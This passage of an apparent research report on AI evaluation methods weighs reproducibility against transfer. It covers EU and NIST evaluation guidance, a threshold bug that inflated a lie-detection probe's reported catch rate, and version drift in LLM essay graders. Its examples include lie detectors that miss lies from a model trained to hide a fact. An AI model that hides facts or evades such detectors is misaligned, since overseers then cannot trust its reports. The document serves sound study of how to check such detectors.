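| The same result on fresh questions | "The detector catches about 90% of this model's lies about geography." |
| A frozen method passes on several models | "Without retraining or a new threshold, the detector worked on all six models we tested. All the lies were about geography." |
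| Only the refitted method passes | "The training recipe worked on all six models, using 500 labelled lies from each." |
| The ranking transfers but the threshold doesn't | "The detector still ranks lies above honest replies on medical questions, but users must set a new threshold." |
| A crossed study with varied results | "Debate added 10 points on average. In a new setting of the same kind, we would expect anything from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 36." |
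| Success depends on a known condition | "Debate helped when judges could check the evidence. It did not help when they couldn't." |
| LLM judges agree, with no valid yardstick | "The five judges gave similar scores. We don't know whether the scores are right." |
| One clean failure | "The detector does not work on all language models. It missed 190 of 200 lies by a model trained to hide a fact." |
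| Nobody can check the answers in the target | "We expect the method to work on more capable systems if judges can still check each step. We have tested this only on questions with known answers." |

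## Reproduction requirements and their effect on transfer tests

Regulators and standards bodies have begun asking for evaluations that others can reproduce, and they also want results that hold outside the test. The two aims compete for the same budget, and a procedure that makes a result easy to repeat can also mean that it holds only in one setting.

### What official documents ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, has the strictest wording. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign to ensure that their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to apply to five to 15 companies.

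The chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and defines reproducibility much as the National Academies do. A company can show that an evaluation is reproducible by having a third party repeat it, by relying on peer review, or by giving the EU's AI Office enough data, code and documentation. The chapter therefore doesn't require anyone to reproduce the evaluation.

A company may show external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use and how diverse it is. A transfer test would be stronger evidence, but it is not required. The suggested ways of showing internal validity come closest to a transfer test, since they include rerunning an evaluation in different environments and varying its parts. None of these standards apply to the lighter evaluations that companies run during development.

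One rule in the chapter relies on results transferring between models. A company can skip independent external evaluation of a new model if it is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the full process. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on quick capability benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The last condition matters most, because two models with the same score can behave very differently outside the test if one was trained on material that resembles it.

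Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding and requires the providers of these models to evaluate them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the act. Other companies have to prove compliance another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

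In the United States, NIST released an initial draft of its guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and invites comments until March 31. The guide appears to have still been a draft in July, when other official guidance cited that version. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarizes the main recommendations, which are that evaluators design tests with external validity in mind, share their data and transcripts, and qualify their claims.

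*Best Practice*, the guidance that cited the draft, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in nine countries and the EU. It is written for outside evaluators who run automated tests of what models can do, and it recommends keeping full logs, recording the exact model version and settings, and making test conditions resemble real use. The recommendations are not binding, and they don't cover tests of how models tend to behave, which would include most tests of honesty.

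| Document | Reproduction | Transfer | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Evaluations must be reproducible, but nobody has to repeat them | External validity required, transfer test optional | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties |
| NIST AI 800-2, initial draft | Recommends sharing details and data | Recommends designing for external validity | No |
| International network's guidance | Recommends logs and version records | Recommends realistic test conditions | No |

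Current reporting falls far short of these recommendations. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template, though some of these settings may be available elsewhere. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether such a gap comes from an error or from a different procedure.

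### Why reproduction should come first

The threshold error in the Goldowsky-Dill lie detection probe shows why a team should reproduce a result before testing whether it transfers. The probe scores each token (a word or word fragment) in a reply and averages these scores to get the reply's score. According to the published description, the threshold was the score that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed. But Cooney and colleagues could match the published performance only by copying the released code, which pooled the tokens from all the ordinary replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceed. Correcting the error lowered the detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

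The difference could have a large effect, though Cooney and colleagues note that nobody would necessarily have expected one. In an invented example, 95 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring about 0.2, and five have ten tokens each, all scoring about 0.6. The short replies contain only 50 of the 19,050 tokens, or 0.3%, so the pooled threshold ends up close to 0.2. All five short replies are above it, so the false positive rate is at least 5% instead of 1%. A threshold that is too low also catches more lies, which makes the detector look better than it is.

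Suppose another laboratory had written its own code from the published description, tried the probe on a new model and found that the probe caught 70% of lies. This would look like a serious failure to transfer if compared with the published 96%, but it is only about three points below the corrected 73.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The error could also have hidden a failure. A laboratory that reused the released code would have reused the faulty threshold. It might have caught 95% of lies on the new model and reported success at a 1% false positive rate when the true rate was higher. A transfer test that shares code with the original study can't reveal a bug in that code unless someone checks the code or measures the false positive rate directly.

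A team could reproduce a detector's score exactly without noticing errors in the dataset's labels, because the reproduction uses the same labels. The hazardous questions behind one of the lie datasets described earlier come from a multiple-choice test called WMDP. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answer key. It flagged 20% of the questions as having the wrong answer marked correct, 8% as ambiguous or having several right answers, and 2% as having no right answer. Spot checks by hand found a similar error rate.

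### The case against exact standardization

Repeating a result is easiest when everyone uses the same prompts, settings and grader. Animal researchers have long standardized their experiments for the same reason, for example by keeping mice of one strain and age in identical cages. Helene Richter, Joseph Garner and Hanno Würbel argued in 2009 that standardization can make results harder to reproduce. If the effect of a treatment depends on the conditions, a standardized experiment measures it only under its own conditions. A second laboratory will standardize too, but its staff, noises and smells will be different, so the two laboratories may get precise results that conflict.

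Richter and colleagues supported the argument with data from several laboratories on how mouse strains differ in behaviour. They proposed deliberately varying the conditions within each experiment, and reported in 2010 that this made results more consistent. Critics disputed the statistics in 2013, but the researchers defended their analysis.

A larger test in 2011 gave the idea only weak support. Six laboratories each compared two strains of mice on five behavioural tests. In one version they kept conditions as uniform as they could, and in the other they varied the animals' age and the objects in their cages. Varying the conditions tended to improve agreement between the laboratories, but too weakly to overcome the large differences between them.

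Changing the laboratory seems to work better than varying the animals' age or cage contents. In 2018, Bernhard Voelkl and colleagues used data from 440 animal studies of 13 treatments to simulate experiments of different designs. Spreading the same number of animals over two to four laboratories instead of one made confidence intervals up to 42 percentage points more likely to contain the overall effect. Age and cage contents were easy to vary but apparently didn't cause the differences between laboratories, whereas a new laboratory changes many conditions at once, including ones nobody has thought of. In AI evaluation, rewording a prompt is an easy change like varying age or cage contents, while using another group's dataset or another family of models is more like changing the laboratory.

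The analogy with animal experiments has limits. Two laboratories can never make their mice identical, so even standardized experiments produce visibly conflicting results. Two teams that run the same open-weight model with the same prompts can get almost identical results, which may hide how much the results depend on those prompts. Varying an AI test is also usually cheaper than varying an animal experiment. But the claim is often about a particular model, and changing the model then changes the question. A developer that wants to know whether its own model lies learns little from averaging over ten others.

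Rewording a prompt can change results more in one setting than in another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) ranked 11 LLM essay graders by how harshly they marked, then reworded the marking instructions and ranked them again. The rank correlations imply that three of the 55 pairs of graders changed order on Portuguese essays, compared with 12 on English ones. Repeating the English test with the original wording would probably have produced much the same ranking, without showing that it depended on the wording.

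Teams can avoid much of this conflict by recording every setting exactly while still varying some of them between runs. The International Network makes a similar distinction, recommending that teams always score outputs with the same criteria and graders but allowing prompts to vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. This is sensible for comparing models, but a study with one fixed grader can't show whether its conclusions depend on that grader, so a transfer test sometimes has to change the graders or criteria.

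### Dividing a budget between settings and repeats

Suppose a team can afford 12 runs of a test. The results have a standard deviation of 8 points between settings and 6 points between repeats in the same setting. If *s* is the number of settings and each gets an equal share of the runs, the standard error of the average is

√(8²/*s* + 6²/12)

More settings reduce the first term, while the second depends only on the total number of runs.

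| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 12 settings, once each | 2.9 |
| 8 settings, four of them run twice | 3.4 |
| 4 settings, three times each | 4.4 |
| 1 setting, 12 times | 8.2 |

The uneven design in the second row gives each setting equal weight in the average.

The team that uses one setting can't estimate the 8.2 from its data, which show only the variation between repeats. It will calculate a standard error of 6/√12, or 1.7, which is correct for a claim about that setting but nearly five times too small for a claim about settings in general.

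Running 12 settings once each gives the most precise average, but the team can't tell whether the results' standard deviation of about 10 points comes from differences between settings, from noise, or from both. A user needs to know which, because averaging several runs reduces noise but doesn't help in a setting where the method fails. Running eight settings, four of them twice, separates the two sources and makes the average only slightly less precise. The estimate of noise will still be rough, since with only four pairs, a measured standard deviation of 6 between repeats would have a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 to 17.

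New settings also tend to cost more than repeats because someone has to collect data and find evaluators. If setting one up costs *C* times as much as a run, the best number of runs per setting is about

√(*C* × 6²/8²)

With *C* = 10 this is 2.4, so the team should run each setting two or three times. For example, ten settings with one run each would cost as much as 110 runs and give a standard error of 3.2. A second run in each setting would raise the cost by 9% and lower the standard error to 2.9.

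Repeated runs can also reveal differences that an average hides. Princeton University's comment points out that two AI agents can have the same accuracy even though one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails unpredictably. Users can learn which tasks to avoid giving the first agent. The researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models, and they want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting.

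### Essay graders that changed between versions

Sunkavalli's essay audit, published in August 2026, measures how harsh and how consistent LLM judges are, as a testing agency would for human examiners. Twelve judges from four developers marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays. Each judge marked each of its essays three times.

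On the Portuguese essays, the harshest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below the human marks, while the most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above them. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, because constant differences don't affect correlation. The human marks came from online correction services and may be inaccurate. But the judges were also harsher than trained raters on the English essays, by 12% to 31% of the scale on average, while the two raters differed from each other by about 1%.

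With the audit's variance estimates, we can repeat the budget calculation on real data. Suppose a school wants to know the average mark judges like these would give an essay, and it can collect at most 12 marks.

| How the school spends 12 marks | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 12 judges, once each | 28 |
| 4 judges, three times each | 46 |
| 1 judge, 12 times | 89 |

This treats the judges as a random sample, but they weren't one. Using more judges also doesn't make the average accurate, since these 12 averaged 88 points below the human marks. Repeated marks from one judge were consistent, but on three of the four sets of English essays, no judge came as close to a trained rater's marks as the other trained rater did.

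The marks also changed whenever one version of a model replaced another:

| Change of version | Change in average mark | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

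A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 during the year would see marks fall by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well. The previous Sonnet update had raised marks, so the school couldn't have predicted the fall from past updates. These were openly labelled new versions, so the results don't show how common silent updates are. Sunkavalli also accessed every model through one hosting platform and can't separate changes in the models from changes in the software that runs them.

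Judges' agreement with people changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change how harsh a judge was without affecting this agreement. Someone who monitors agreement may therefore notice that a judge has changed, but won't learn how much its marks have changed. A more direct check is to save a judge's marks on a fixed set of essays and have the new version mark the same essays. With 20 essays, this detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays.

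With human marks for 100 essays, a school could also correct each version's average. This removed almost all of the false 133-point fall, usually leaving an error of less than 13 points. But across all the judges, the typical error on a single essay fell only from 191 points to 160, because the judges still ranked the essays differently from the human marks.

Another part of the audit shows that a comparison across settings can mislead. Examiners sometimes let their general impression of an essay influence their separate marks for criteria such as grammar and argument. The planned analysis compared LLM judges on the Portuguese essays with human raters on the English ones, and the judges seemed more prone to this. Sunkavalli then had the judges mark some of the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and the difference reversed. No judge, on either set of essays, was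 more prone to it than the worse of the two raters. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The evidence for this is weaker than usual because Sunkavalli controls the files that hold the dated record, and the copy on a public registry was posted after the data collection. But the paper reports several predictions that failed, so selective reporting seems less likely.

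### When nobody can repeat the test exactly

Sunkavalli also lost access to one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4, during the study. To check that the hosted models weren't changing, Sunkavalli had each judge mark 12 fixed essays, called canaries, at intervals with randomness turned off. After the Portuguese essays were finished, all 12 canary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 failed because the provider had classed it as a legacy model and cut off access for accounts like Sunkavalli's. The model had marked the canaries successfully only once, less than three minutes before its last Portuguese essay, so the check shows little about whether it had changed earlier in the run.

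Sunkavalli saved every request and response, so other researchers can still reproduce the analysis, but they can't check whether Claude Sonnet 4 would give the same marks again. Future tests can include an open-weight model alongside the hosted ones. Anyone who keeps a copy of that model can rerun it years later. If its results still match, a bug in the new code is a less likely explanation for a change in the hosted models' results.

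The same hosted model can also differ between providers at the same time, for example because one has compressed it to save memory. The International Network advises evaluators to begin by running a few practice questions and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. This partial reproduction takes little effort, and it would probably catch a badly degraded model but miss a small change.

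Keeping test questions private stops developers from training on them, deliberately or not, and getting scores that are too high, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. NIST took this approach in an evaluation programme it launched in 2026, which uses blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The organizer or a trusted third party can still rerun such a test. The EU code allows for this by letting companies release their materials securely to the AI Office.

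Outsiders can also write new questions by the same procedure, which makes the study a replication. If the scores differ, the reason may be that the new questions are harder or easier than the originals. The organizer could help check this by running one unchanged model on both sets.

Datasets sometimes become unavailable. The official copy of SummEval, the summaries that experts and crowdworkers rated so differently, was no longer publicly accessible on August 30, 2026. Narayanan used a copy from another project and checked that it had the right numbers of summaries and ratings. The crowdworkers' agreement with one another was close to the published figure (0.496 compared with 0.492), and the experts' agreement matched figures from a separate study.

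These checks make a serious error unlikely, but they can't prove that every rating is original. If the original researchers had published a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, it would show whether any rating had been changed. Sunkavalli uses a checksum for the English essays because the competition rules forbid redistributing them. The released materials contain the scores and a program that checks whether a user's own copy of the essays is the right one.

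Choosing the wrong copy can make a reproduction impossible or misleading. One alternative version of SummEval contains only averaged scores, so nobody could use it to compare the two panels. Another has 1,700 summaries from 17 systems instead of 1,600 from 16. Even in the copy Narayanan used, the ID refers to the news article, not the summary, so a program that treats it as a unique summary ID could reduce 1,600 summaries to 100.

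### When a transfer test can replace a reproduction

A successful transfer test can make a reproduction less necessary if the new team wrote its own code and collected its own data. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a bug produced the original result. The method has a 60% chance of passing in the new setting if the result was sound, but only a 10% chance if it came from a bug. A pass then lowers the chance of a bug from 20% to 4%, which would leave most people little reason to check the original code.

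A failed transfer test is harder to interpret. With the same numbers, it raises the chance of a bug only to 36%, so it is still more likely that the method worked in the original setting and didn't transfer. The team would have to reproduce the original result to find out. If the original model or data are gone, the best substitute is to test the method in the closest available setting. If it works there, poor transfer becomes more likely, but the original result remains unconfirmed.

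The reasoning also changes if the new test uses the original code. Suppose the bug inflates scores everywhere and gives an affected method a 90% chance of passing. A pass then raises the chance of a bug from 20% to 27%. Shared labels cause the same problem, because a detector that has learned a flaw in the answer key will succeed on any test that uses that key.

A transfer test can't confirm the size of the original effect, either. If a probe catches 75% of lies on a new model, that supports the claim that such probes can work, but the original rate could have been either 96% or 73%. Someone deciding whether a detector is good enough for a particular model needs a correct figure for that model, and successful tests on ten other models can't show whether a company made a mistake when it tested its own.
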